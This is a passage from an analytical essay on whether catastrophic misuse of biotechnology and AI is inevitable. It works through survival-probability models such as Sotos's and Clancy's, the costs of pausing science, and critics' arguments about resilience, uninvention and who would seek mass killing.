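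The danger of devastation has to be weighed against the danger of tyranny. Suppose the vulnerable world hypothesis has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that worldwide surveillance would prevent devastation in half of the cases where it is true. Surveillance would then reduce the risk of devastation by 10 percentage points. If it also brought a more than 10 percent chance of an equally bad tyranny, it would make the world more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but the example shows why supporters of mass surveillance must argue both that a black ball is possible and that surveillance would be safer than what it prevents. A tyranny that nobody could overthrow might be worse than the death of 15 percent of the world's population, the threshold for devastation.

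How intrusive prevention must be depends on what governments have to watch. The halt that Barnett and Scher favor would rely heavily on monitoring and controlling specialized computer chips, which is far less intrusive than putting a camera around everyone's neck. They rate the resulting risk of misuse as low, compared with high if governments mostly leave AI companies alone. But they rate the risk of locking in a harmful political order, such as a stable global dictatorship, as middling. Tabarrok, who distrusts world government, accepts that international monitoring of the riskiest technologies could be worthwhile and notes that agreements and inspections have restrained nuclear weapons. He and Bostrom therefore largely agree about modest controls at choke points, but disagree about a world in which dangerous work no longer has to pass through one.

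## Mathematical models: when disaster becomes certain

John Sotos, a physician, built a simple model of how quickly a small yearly risk to civilization adds up. It has two parameters: E, the number of individuals or groups with the means to end civilization, and P, the probability that any one of them does so in a given year.

### Sotos's formula

The chance that a particular actor does not end civilization this year is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently of one another, the chance that none of them does is (1 − P)^E. Civilization faces the same risk every year, so its chance of surviving y years is

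S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median lifetime is the value of y at which this chance falls to one half. Taking logarithms gives

y = ln 2 / (−E ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP),

because −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P when P is small. The average lifetime is longer than the median, just under 1/(EP), since a few lucky civilizations last for a very long time.

To estimate E, Sotos counted authors in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. Roughly 180,000 of them had five or more papers on genetic techniques. With that E, the median lifetime is about 39 years if P is one in ten million and about 3,900 years if P is one in a billion. Cutting E tenfold, to 18,000 people, multiplies either lifetime by ten.

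Sotos concluded that civilization's median survival time is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society. With 180,000 actors, a median of a few centuries requires a P of around one in a hundred million, and it is very hard to say whether that is optimistic. If one person in a million wants mass destruction, the low end of Bostrom's guess, a P of one in ten million means that each such person has a 10 percent chance every year of trying to end civilization and succeeding. That seems high, given that nobody has ever done it. The historical record is also too short to settle the matter. Even if all 180,000 authors had the ability today, it would take about 166 years without an attack to rule out a P of one in ten million with 95 percent confidence.

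The count of authors is also a loose proxy for E, because it measures experience with genetic techniques rather than the ability to make a pathogen that would end civilization. Nobody is known to have that ability. Someone who has written five papers may be a statistician, or a laboratory head who hasn't done an experiment in years, and many skilled people in companies never publish. The 39 years should therefore be counted from the day all these people acquire the ability, if they ever do.

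But E might not stay at 180,000. It might double every ten years if AI gave people outside laboratories the necessary skills. With a P of one in a billion, the median would then fall from about 3,900 years to 81. By that time about 48 million people would have the ability.

### What the formula leaves out

P is the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. The formula gives the same result for any split between the two, but the split changes how often people would try. With 180,000 actors and a P of one in ten million, there would be one attempt every 56 years if every attempt succeeded. If only one in a hundred succeeded, there would be almost two attempts a year, and police and doctors would have many failures to learn from.

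Most successful attacks would also fall far short of ending civilization. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgment and base rates to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. If AI raised the share of people with science degrees who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The median wait for one would then fall from about 460 years to 69. The paper estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths per year, which works out to about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. This is roughly a thousandth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

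People who survive an attack can prepare for the next one. Clancy points out that funding for the American institute that studies infectious diseases rose sharply after AIDS appeared in the 1980s, and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. Researchers also started more clinical trials for Covid-19 than their response to other diseases would have predicted, given its potential death toll. Suppose the first attack has a 20 percent chance of ending civilization, and people learn enough from each attack they survive to halve the danger of the next. Civilization then has a 65 percent chance of surviving infinitely many attacks, compared with no chance if people learned nothing. But attackers can learn too, and the first serious attack might succeed.

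Assuming that attacks are independent can make the risk look too low or too high. Bostrom expects one attack to give other people the idea, but this can't happen in Sotos's model, where the first attack ends civilization. In a model where attacks can fail, imitation would increase their number. But if the average number of attempts stays the same, imitation clusters them and leaves more years without any, so civilization is more likely to get through a given period untouched.

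### Differences between people and uncertainty about everyone

Sotos's formula gives every actor the same P, although people differ. He argues that any spread in P shortens survival, which is correct if the spread consists of fixed differences between actors. If two actors each have a 10 percent chance of ending civilization this year, it survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If one has no chance and the other has a 20 percent chance, the average is the same, but the probability of survival falls to 80 percent.

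The effect is tiny when P is small. If 180,000 people have an average P of one in ten million, moving the entire risk to a single person lowers the median lifetime only from 38.5 years to 38.2.

The spread may instead reflect uncertainty about a P that everybody shares. Nobody knows, for example, how hard a civilization-ending pathogen would be to make. If it is harder than feared, it will be harder for all 180,000 people. This kind of spread *raises* the expected chance of survival.

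Suppose P is the same for everyone and is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The chance of surviving for 1,000 years is practically zero at the higher value and 84 percent at the lower one, so overall it is about 42 percent. Putting the average P, about one in 20 million, into the formula would instead give 0.01 percent. The results differ because the survival curve bends upward as a function of P, which makes the average of its values greater than its value at the average P (Jensen's inequality).

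Survival is also evidence about P. In the same example, a century without disaster raises the probability that P has the lower value from 50 to 86 percent. The best estimate of the yearly risk falls from 0.9 percent to less than 0.3 percent, although the true risk has not changed.

Even with this kind of uncertainty, disaster would eventually come, because both possible values of P are above zero. But if there is a 20 percent chance that P is zero, perhaps because no such weapon is possible, the chance of surviving forever is at least 20 percent.

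### Cooper and the silence of the sky

Before Sotos, the mathematician Joshua Cooper (2013) had argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that bioterrorism destroys every technological civilization. The paradox dates to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos why nobody had seen any sign of extraterrestrials. Cooper answers that any species that reaches the space age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

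Cooper's parameters, as Sotos quotes them, imply about a thousand releases of such pathogens a year, or one every nine hours. If one release in a thousand succeeded, the median civilization would last about eight months. For it to last a century, no more than about one release in 144,000 could succeed. If Sotos quotes the parameters correctly, Cooper's conclusion follows largely from his assumption about how often people attack.

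Sotos offers his model as a possible solution to the paradox. If the risk is constant, half of all civilizations survive one median lifetime, a quarter survive two, and only about one in 10^24 (2^80) survives 80. He considers this severe enough to count as the "Great Filter", Hanson's term for an obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading across the stars.

But the calculation assumes that every civilization faces about the same risk. Suppose that one civilization in a million has a P a thousand times lower than the rest, because its members are more peaceful or its biology is harder to attack. Almost 95 percent of these safer civilizations would still exist after 80 times the median lifetime of the others. About one civilization in a million would survive, instead of one in 10^24.

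*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) raises a similar objection to all theories in which civilizations destroy themselves. To explain the silence, the destruction has to be extremely reliable, because even if 99 percent of civilizations wiped themselves out, the remaining 1 percent would leave most of the puzzle unsolved. People take such theories seriously because they would solve the puzzle, not because anyone has independent evidence for them. The paper's main result is that once researchers properly account for what they don't know, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the Milky Way, or even in the observable universe. The silence would then need no special explanation, and it gives no reason for pessimism about human survival. The risk that someone will use biology to end civilization has to be judged from evidence about people and biology.

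### When disaster is inevitable

All these examples depend on how the risk changes over time. The hazard rate, h(t), is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Sotos's model it is constant and approximately equal to EP. More generally, if H is the hazard rate added up over all future time, the chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−H).

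"Inevitable" can therefore be defined exactly, since catastrophe is certain in the long run if and only if the total hazard is infinite. A constant hazard of 1 percent a year has an infinite total. So does a constant hazard of one in a trillion a year, although at that rate the catastrophe would probably not happen before the Sun dies.

If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent a year and declines continuously at 5 percent a year, the total hazard over all time is 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−0.2), or about 82 percent, even though the hazard never reaches zero.

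Disaster can be certain even if the hazard keeps falling. A hazard might also start at 1 percent and at first decline at 5 percent a year, but then decline more and more slowly, so that it falls to a half of its starting value after 20 years, a third after 40 and a quarter after 60. The hazard after t years is 0.01/(1 + t/20). Its total grows without limit, which makes disaster certain, but the disaster may take a very long time to come. The chance of avoiding it is still 46 percent after 1,000 years and 11 or 12 percent after a million. For the first decade or so, people would find it hard to tell whether the hazard was following this path or declining at a steady 5 percent a year.

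Long-run certainty may also matter less than it sounds. If the hazard fell by 5 percent a year but leveled off at 0.01 percent, perhaps because no defense is perfect, disaster would again be certain. Yet the median wait would be about 5,000 years, and the chance of getting through the next century would be 81 percent, almost the same as if the hazard kept falling. With a constant hazard of 1 percent, that chance would be only 37 percent. For policy today, the size of the hazard over the next hundred years matters much more than whether its total over all time is infinite.

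### Which restraint changes the outcome

The table compares several kinds of restraint and protection under two assumptions. In the first, the hazard stays at 1 percent a year. In the second, it starts at 1 percent and declines by 5 percent a year because defenses improve.

| Measure | Constant hazard: chance of avoiding disaster for 100 years | Constant hazard: chance of avoiding it forever | Falling hazard: chance of avoiding it forever |
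|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% | 82% |
| Ten-year delay, with no progress on defenses during it | 41% | 0% | 82% |
| Ten-year delay while defenses keep improving | n/a | n/a | 89% |
| Halving the number of able people for good | 61% | 0% | 90% |
| Defenses that improve twice as fast | n/a | n/a | 90% |

If the hazard is constant, delays and partial controls only postpone the disaster. Postponement is still valuable because people get to live in the meantime. But only something that ends the hazard, or makes it fall fast enough, can change the eventual outcome.

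If the hazard is already falling fast enough, much more modest measures have a permanent effect. Halving the number of people able to cause a catastrophe halves the total hazard. A delay reduces the hazard permanently only if defenses improve in the meantime, which is the mathematical case for differential technological development. A ten-year moratorium during which nobody works on protection only postpones the danger.

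In these models, halving the number of willing people would have the same effect as halving the number of able people. Bostrom's much lower estimate of 5 or 10 percent applies to technologies that almost anyone could use.

Relinquishing a dangerous technology would eliminate the hazard if everyone did so forever. Von Neumann doubted that any ban could last, but a temporary ban might be enough if it held until lasting protection arrived. If the ban had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year and protection had a 2 percent chance of arriving, protection would come before the collapse half the time. If more research raised protection's chance to 4 percent a year, it would come first two times out of three. If research never produced protection, the ban would only delay the hazard, by 50 years on average.

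### Would a pause be worth its cost?

Restraint also has drawbacks, which these models leave out. Clancy tried to weigh them against the benefits by asking what would happen if all science stopped for one year. The pause would delay by a year the start of what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups or individuals can engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones. It would also delay the benefits of science.

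Clancy explains the tradeoff with a simple example. A parent knows that the time of perils will begin when their child is born, and that everyone will then face an extra yearly risk d of dying in an engineered pandemic. The parent can delay this by pausing science for one year. Without the pause, the child and the future grandchild each face one more year of risk, an expected loss of 2d lifetimes of welfare. The benefits of the extra year of science arrive so slowly that only the grandchild gets them. Clancy estimates that they would improve the grandchild's lifetime welfare by 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. The break-even risk is half the sum, or about 0.19 percent a year. If d is higher, the parent should choose the delay.

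His full model adds up the welfare of everyone alive now and in the future. The most important inputs are as follows.

- A discovery takes 74 years to benefit the average person, 20 to become a technology in the leading countries and 54 to spread around the world. An engineered pandemic could spread in weeks or months.
- A year without science would eventually leave incomes about 0.25 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.
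- Science accounts, directly or indirectly, for about 56 percent of the growth in life expectancy.
- The time of perils starts in 15 years.
- Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the world changes so much, for instance through transformative AI, that past trends no longer say anything about the effects of science.

Clancy based d on forecasts from a tournament of biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The table shows how much good a dollar spent on science does compared with a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. The simpler version of the model assumes the health gains continue indefinitely, while the more realistic version assumes they shrink over time.

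| Extra yearly risk of death | Simpler version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 69 |
| 0.0021% (superforecasters) | 326 | 68 |
| 0.0385% (experts) | 239 | 48 |

The returns fall to zero only when the extra risk reaches about 0.15 percent a year in the simpler version and 0.13 percent in the more realistic one. Clancy calculates that a risk close to the higher figure is equivalent to bioterrorism that kills 1 percent of humanity every six and a half years. As long as civilization recovers from every attack, his model weighs clearly against pausing science as a whole.

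Extinction makes the answer much less clear. In the more realistic version, Clancy's figures imply that, under the experts' forecasts, a year of science has a net benefit worth about eight days of the whole world's present welfare. It also adds one more year with a 0.023 percent chance of extinction. That risk cancels the benefit if everything that would follow the time of perils is worth 95 years of the world's present welfare. Anyone who accepts the experts' forecasts and values the future more highly than that should prefer the pause. Under the superforecasters' forecasts, which put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.00016 percent, the threshold is about 19,000 years. In the simpler version, the threshold is about 470 years under the experts' forecasts and 91,000 years under the superforecasters'.

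Even the experts' forecasts do not make extinction inevitable in this model. The yearly chance of extinction stays constant during the time of perils, but the 2 percent chance of radical change means the period will eventually end. The probability that extinction comes first is about 1.1 percent.

Clancy describes two situations in which faster science would be good even if the danger were great. In the first, the discoveries that make engineered pandemics possible may already be published, and only AI is needed to make them usable. A pause could then delay the benefits of science without delaying the danger. In the second, faster science might end the time of perils earlier by producing better defenses. Clancy takes this idea from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which growth makes each year more dangerous but also makes society rich enough to spend much more on safety.

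He estimates only about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction. He gets this by multiplying a 25 percent chance that the experts are right, a 50 percent chance that the dangerous discoveries have not yet been made, and a 50 percent chance that faster science could not end the danger sooner. He acknowledges that the losses in that 6 percent of cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he is reluctant to calculate the balance because doing so would take the model too far from historical experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually risky fields such as gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

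Such exceptions may be more important than his headline results suggest, because hardly anyone proposes to stop all of science. Suppose a single field provides 1 percent of the benefits of science but is responsible for bringing the time of perils forward. Pausing that field would lose only about a hundredth of the benefits lost by pausing all of science, so the break-even risk falls to between 0.001 and 0.002 percent a year. Both groups forecast a higher risk than that. On these assumptions, pausing the field would be worthwhile even if the superforecasters are right and extinction is impossible, provided that the pause delayed the danger by a year.

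## Theory: the view that people and institutions decide

The models above take as inputs the number of people willing to misuse a technology, the quality of defenses, and how fast both change. Many of Joy's critics think the debate should focus on these inputs, because people and institutions determine them.

The critics hold three different positions. Some say that tools are neutral and that their users' motives decide what happens. Some say that society shapes which technologies people build and how they use them, so nobody can predict the future from a technology alone. Others expect defenses, laws and habits to catch up with a new danger as they usually have. A person can hold all three, but evidence against one may not weaken the others.

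### Neutral tools and rare killers

Von Neumann called technology neutral and Kurzweil called it a double-edged sword, but neither concluded that people were safe. If a tool can be used for any purpose, giving it to everyone includes giving it to extreme individuals. Neutrality is therefore reassuring only to those who believe that very few people both want mass destruction and could cause it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended this view in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He argued that mass destruction takes intelligence, patience and usually colleagues. People with those advantages rarely want to kill strangers at random, and people who do want to are often incompetent. He also used Kevin Kelly's argument that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, and any of them may make a mistake, give up or tell someone. Pinker was confident enough to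 bet against the astronomer Martin Rees, who expected a biological disaster.

Pinker's argument multiplies several small fractions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8,000 people want mass destruction and one in a thousand of them could make a weapon. One in ten of those would keep at it for years, half would escape the police, and one weapon in ten would work. The expected number of successful attackers is then 0.04. The argument could fail if AI raised some of these fractions. If ten times as many of the 8,000 could make a weapon and each weapon were three times as likely to work, the expected number would rise to 1.2. Kelly's point would also weaken, because an attacker who gets help from software needs fewer accomplices who might talk, although the company that runs the software may notice.

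Others doubt that willing people are rare. Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, point to a wave of cyberattacks as a sign that there is "absolutely no shortage" of people who would tell AI to create deadly pathogens. Cyberattacks are poor evidence for this because, as Kurzweil observed in 2000, more people write and release computer viruses because they seldom kill anyone. Asking a chatbot for a deadly pathogen also shows much less commitment than Pinker argues a successful attacker would need.

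In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the idea that tools are neutral. He argued that a design can settle a social question, and gave the example of low bridges on Long Island that kept buses, and therefore poor people, off the roads to the beach. Historians have since disputed whether the planner Robert Moses intended this. More relevant here, Winner also argued that some technologies require, or at least strongly favor, particular political arrangements. His clearest case was the atomic bomb, which he said requires a strict, centralized chain of command for as long as it exists.

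Bostrom's case for surveillance has the same form, since he argues that a weapon anyone could make would require constant policing. Winner still wanted societies to examine technologies before committing to them, so he did not conclude that people are helpless. People who think all tools are neutral cannot consistently give this reason for restraint, because a contagious weapon itself differs from one that harms only those it touches, whatever the user's motives.

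### Society as a brake

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of the copier company Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid made the fullest case that society shapes technology. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accused Joy of tunnel vision for following a technology's path forward as if nothing outside it could change its direction. They recalled the physicist R. M. Langer, who in 1940 predicted household nuclear power and cars that ran on a reactor the size of a typewriter, and who considered the remaining difficulties mere details. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running in 2001. Engineering problems, costs, protests, regulators and rival fuel producers had intervened.

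Brown and Duguid's best example was the more recent case of genetically engineered food. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought its triumph was inevitable. Within a few years European regulators, Indian protesters and consumers in many countries had made it a commercial liability. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, an engineered corn, and then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with contaminated crops. Brown and Duguid call the process co-evolution, because technology and society each change the other.

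Social pressure worked on these companies because they needed customers, investors and permits, which an extreme individual does not need. Brown and Duguid partly recognize this in a footnote, accepting that isolated people like Kaczynski can be dangerous but doubting that they endanger society at large. Joy's main argument was that self-replication might enable such people to do so.

Brown and Duguid answer the point about replication by arguing that nothing copies itself in isolation, since every organism or machine depends on an environment that people can change. Hand washing, sanitary codes and disease tracking all changed the environment in which diseases spread. Malthus did not allow for such changes when he extrapolated in the eighteenth century that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000. It grew about sixfold. Brown and Duguid add that a virus that kills too efficiently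 destroys its own hosts, and that human hosts, unlike seaweed, can organize against it.

This is a better argument against extinction than against catastrophe. The 1918 influenza was catastrophic without running out of hosts. Brown and Duguid concede that society may suffer "a good deal of destruction" from these technologies, and deny only that this would easily lead to annihilation. Someone could agree with them entirely and still expect an attack that kills millions.

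Their own forecasts had mixed success. They were right that molecular assemblers were far away. But they expected it to be a long time before machines could converse or had common sense, and AI systems now converse fluently. Someone who looks only at social obstacles can underestimate a technology as badly as Langer overestimated one.

In a later essay, Winner accepted that theories of social shaping are useful for reconstructing past choices but called them "distinctly impotent" on matters before us now (quoted by the historian G. Pascal Zachary in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*, 2026). Brown and Duguid at least proposed a remedy, which was to create new institutions modeled on the associations and laws that Americans created in the early twentieth century in response to industrialization, and on the agencies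 that followed the atomic bomb. But they did not design any or explain how one would find a person working alone.

### Can people uninvent a weapon?

In Bostrom's urn metaphor, a ball cannot be put back once it is drawn. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had already given a reason to doubt this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They studied the history of the bomb's development and spread, as well as designers' recollections, and concluded that much of the necessary knowledge was tacit, held by people rather than in documents. If design work stopped and the last designers trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

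The Manhattan Project supports the claim. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that its physicists at first thought producing plutonium or enriched uranium would be the hard part and turning either into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

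If this is right, a broken ban does not bring the weapon back at once. In the earlier example, the ban has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year and lasting protection has a 2 percent chance of arriving, so protection comes first half the time. If reinventing the weapon takes ten years after a collapse, protection has ten more years to arrive, and its chance of coming before the weapon rises to about 59 percent. Other governments would also have those ten years to notice the attempt.

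Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from designers to the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings that sustains nuclear weapons. Ritchie argues that disarmament becomes harder to reverse as each of these decays.

Biological weapons would be harder to uninvent than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons design has few other uses, so the skill can die out when governments stop funding it. Medicine depends on laboratory biology, and universities teach it to new students every year, so only the know-how specific to weapons could be lost. Uninvention also would not protect against a recipe so simple that anyone could follow it, which is what Bostrom fears. And AI might supply some of the know-how that used to require a teacher, a possibility researchers have begun to test in controlled trials.

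### Giving up less

Kurzweil thought that he and Joy disagreed about "granularity", meaning how broadly to give up technology. Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to abandon all of it, Joy wanted to stop research in certain fields, and Kurzweil would give up only particular designs within a field. Kurzweil supported his position by quoting Kaczynski's argument that modern medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics, computing and much else, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts are entangled and concluded that society must live with the bad parts and manage them.

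Kurzweil gives two examples of what he calls "fine-grained" relinquishment. The Foresight Institute, founded by Drexler, had proposed that engineers forgo machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle had designed a "broadcast architecture", in which machines would have to get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server. Kurzweil admits that this architecture is impossible in biology, at least until people can replace DNA. His best examples therefore come from a technology that does not exist, and he does not list the biological work that scientists should forgo.

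Kurzweil also warned that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. MacKenzie and Spinardi's work suggests instead that a hidden group's expertise might decay, because the group would lose the experienced colleagues, new students and suppliers that an open field provides. Defenders would lose these too, which is the more serious problem.

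The philosopher Max More focused on that loss in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, since six billion people would never agree to it, and he thought partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the power to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He also thought relinquishment could lead to deaths, because genetic engineering might cure diseases that kill people every day. In his view Joy, like Pascal in his wager about God, had made caution look harmless by ignoring what people would lose by it.

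More's comparison with disarmament holds only when the abandoned work would have produced a defense, as with vaccine research. A country that gives up a project to make a virus deadlier may lose very little protection, and it removes one place from which the virus could escape or an insider could steal it. More allowed for voluntary, narrow relinquishment where a safer path exists. He also dismissed genetic engineering as an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, a ranking that few people who worry about misuse would accept today.

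For the dangers that remain, Kurzweil relied on adaptation. When computer viruses first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Instead, an "immune system" of countermeasures developed, and he estimated that the damage was much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers. He expected a far more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale. This may be true, but a more intense response is not necessarily a faster one. A company can send a software patch to millions of machines overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered.

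### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed recent case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that a long causal chain runs from a new capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They do not use "normal" to mean harmless or trivial. They reject technological determinism and call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

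Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training AI models to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defense against misuse, because the harm lies in how an attacker combines many innocent steps. A model asked for a persuasive email, for example, has no way to detect whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. In their view, the main defenses belong at the later stages where attackers have to act. These include email filters, secure browsers and trained staff to stop fraud, and purchase controls and order screening to stop biological weapons.

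Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. They argue that enforcement would have to become ever harsher, because the knowledge of how to build such systems is already widespread and costs keep falling. Nonproliferation would also create a single point of failure, since a society that had relied on secrecy would have no other defense if one model leaked. They prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. They consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the defenses that work against existing bioterrorists will also work against those who use AI.

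That last step leaves out the number of attempts. If screening stops 95 percent of attempts, the chance of stopping all of them is 60 percent when there are ten and 0.6 percent when there are a hundred. AI could also help an attacker get past the screening.

In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They now stressed that their reassurance about jobs does not apply to misuse. AI changes the economy slowly because companies take years to reorganize, but an attacker can use a new capability immediately. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the capability.

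If organizations adopt new technology slowly, so do the hospitals, schools and power companies that have to defend against its misuse, which is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's theory. They acknowledge that such places are "under-defended" and that the transition will not be smooth by default. Their main evidence that defenders can still win is the history of computer security. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and software became safer because defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems. Before defenses caught up, however, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and a similar delay in biology might kill a great many people.

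The essay also compares AI with nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, while AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. It concludes that governments should invest in resilience. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a post on an online forum, is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear and biological weapons have stayed with a few states partly because they were difficult and expensive to make, so the institutions that contained them have never had to contain a cheap weapon. Both pieces start from the lack of a bottleneck, but they disagree about whether defenses can make up for it.

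Resilience also has to be built before it can protect anyone. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the original essay, Narayanan judged that preparations for catastrophic risks were "on track". The May essay, however, calls government efforts "underwhelming" and blames a rigid policy process. It warns that governments that neglect resilience may later resort to drastic controls that are more burdensome and less effective.

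They have also qualified their view of AI's future. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity makes the future unlike the past. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization that takes self-improvement seriously. They wrote that resilience, the most neglected defense, "must become central".

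Resilience and restraint can be combined. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends stronger public health and cyber defenses, but adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". It also recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favor attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan object to lasting controls, but even they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A delay of a few months helps only if defenders use it to prepare.

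### How talk of inevitability changes decisions

If people and institutions decide the outcome, people's beliefs about it may affect it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the belief that AI will inevitably transform society back to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to predict that by 2025 technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable. Ten years later he added a social reason, arguing that people would stop at nothing because the advantages of getting there first would be so great.

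Fisher and Severini conclude that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was. A company that thinks its rivals will build a technology anyway has little reason to hold back, and its haste then confirms the rivals' belief. The rapid progress in AI since they wrote doesn't show whether they are right, because we would expect it whether AI was inevitable all along or the belief started the race. But companies and states would compete for money and power even if nobody believed AI was inevitable, so belief is probably only part of the cause.

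Zachary finds an earlier case in the August 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein, which warned that a new type of bomb was possible. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which was meant to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany never mounted a sustained effort, so the case shows that people can build a technology they fear because they assume somebody else is about to. It does not show that Roosevelt chose badly, since he could not have known about Germany's lack of effort at the time.

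Warnings can also help prevent the disasters they predict. Brown and Duguid thought that prophets like Oppenheimer tend to prove themselves wrong because they alarm society into acting. A warning's effect may depend on what the prophet calls inevitable. People who believe the technology is coming regardless have a reason to build it first, while people who believe misuse will follow once the technology exists have a reason to delay it or prepare defenses. Amodei holds both beliefs, which helps explain why he warns about AI while building it.

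### What evidence would favor this view

Both sides can explain almost anything that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis strikes many readers as almost a tautology, and Bostrom's hypothesis gives no date. But the two views lead to different expectations about several observable things.

The simplest test of this view is whether attempts increase as ability spreads. If a lack of means holds killers back, serious attempts should become more common as more people acquire the means. If the number of able people grew a hundredfold and attempts hardly increased, motives or institutions would have to be the reason. A low number of attempts proves little while almost nobody has the ability.

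Failed plots would support the view that people and institutions decide if the plotters had the skill but lost interest, preferred a smaller target or were reported by acquaintances. They would support Joy's view if the plotters persisted for years and failed only at the technical work, since better tools might have let them succeed.

Comparing countries would also help test Brown and Duguid's view, which implies that the same technology should do much less harm where laboratories, police and public health services work well. If a weapon did similar damage everywhere, that would suggest its own properties matter more than these institutions. A successful ban would support their view most if the technology were cheap, useful and easy to hide, because the difficulty of obtaining materials could not then explain the success.

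Testing the claim that defenses keep pace requires measuring speed, because arguments alone will not settle it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. A better test is to compare how long attackers take to exploit a new capability with how long defenders take to protect against it. The comparison should focus on small hospitals, schools and poor countries, because most people are still exposed if only large technology companies get protection in time. Adaptation is working if protection reaches these places before the attacks do.

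## The record of people who sought mass killing

People who argue that misuse is inevitable assume that someone willing to kill on a vast scale will also be able to. In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but hardly looked at the people who might use them. Torres imagines that everybody on Earth has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it.

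### Who would press the button?

A person who presses a button that kills everyone must be willing to die and want everyone else to die. Most terrorists don't meet this description, because they want to change the world and live in it afterward. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. The same reasoning excludes nearly all states. The requirements are less strict for an attacker who wants to end civilization but not the species, because that attacker could hope to survive.

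Torres sorts the possible culprits into five classes. One is superintelligent AI, for which history offers no cases. The table shows the other four.

| Class | Examples | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| People with private grievances | The Columbine school shooters (1999); Marvin Heemeyer (2004) | The shooters killed 13 people and themselves. Heemeyer wrecked a town's buildings with an armored bulldozer and killed only himself. |
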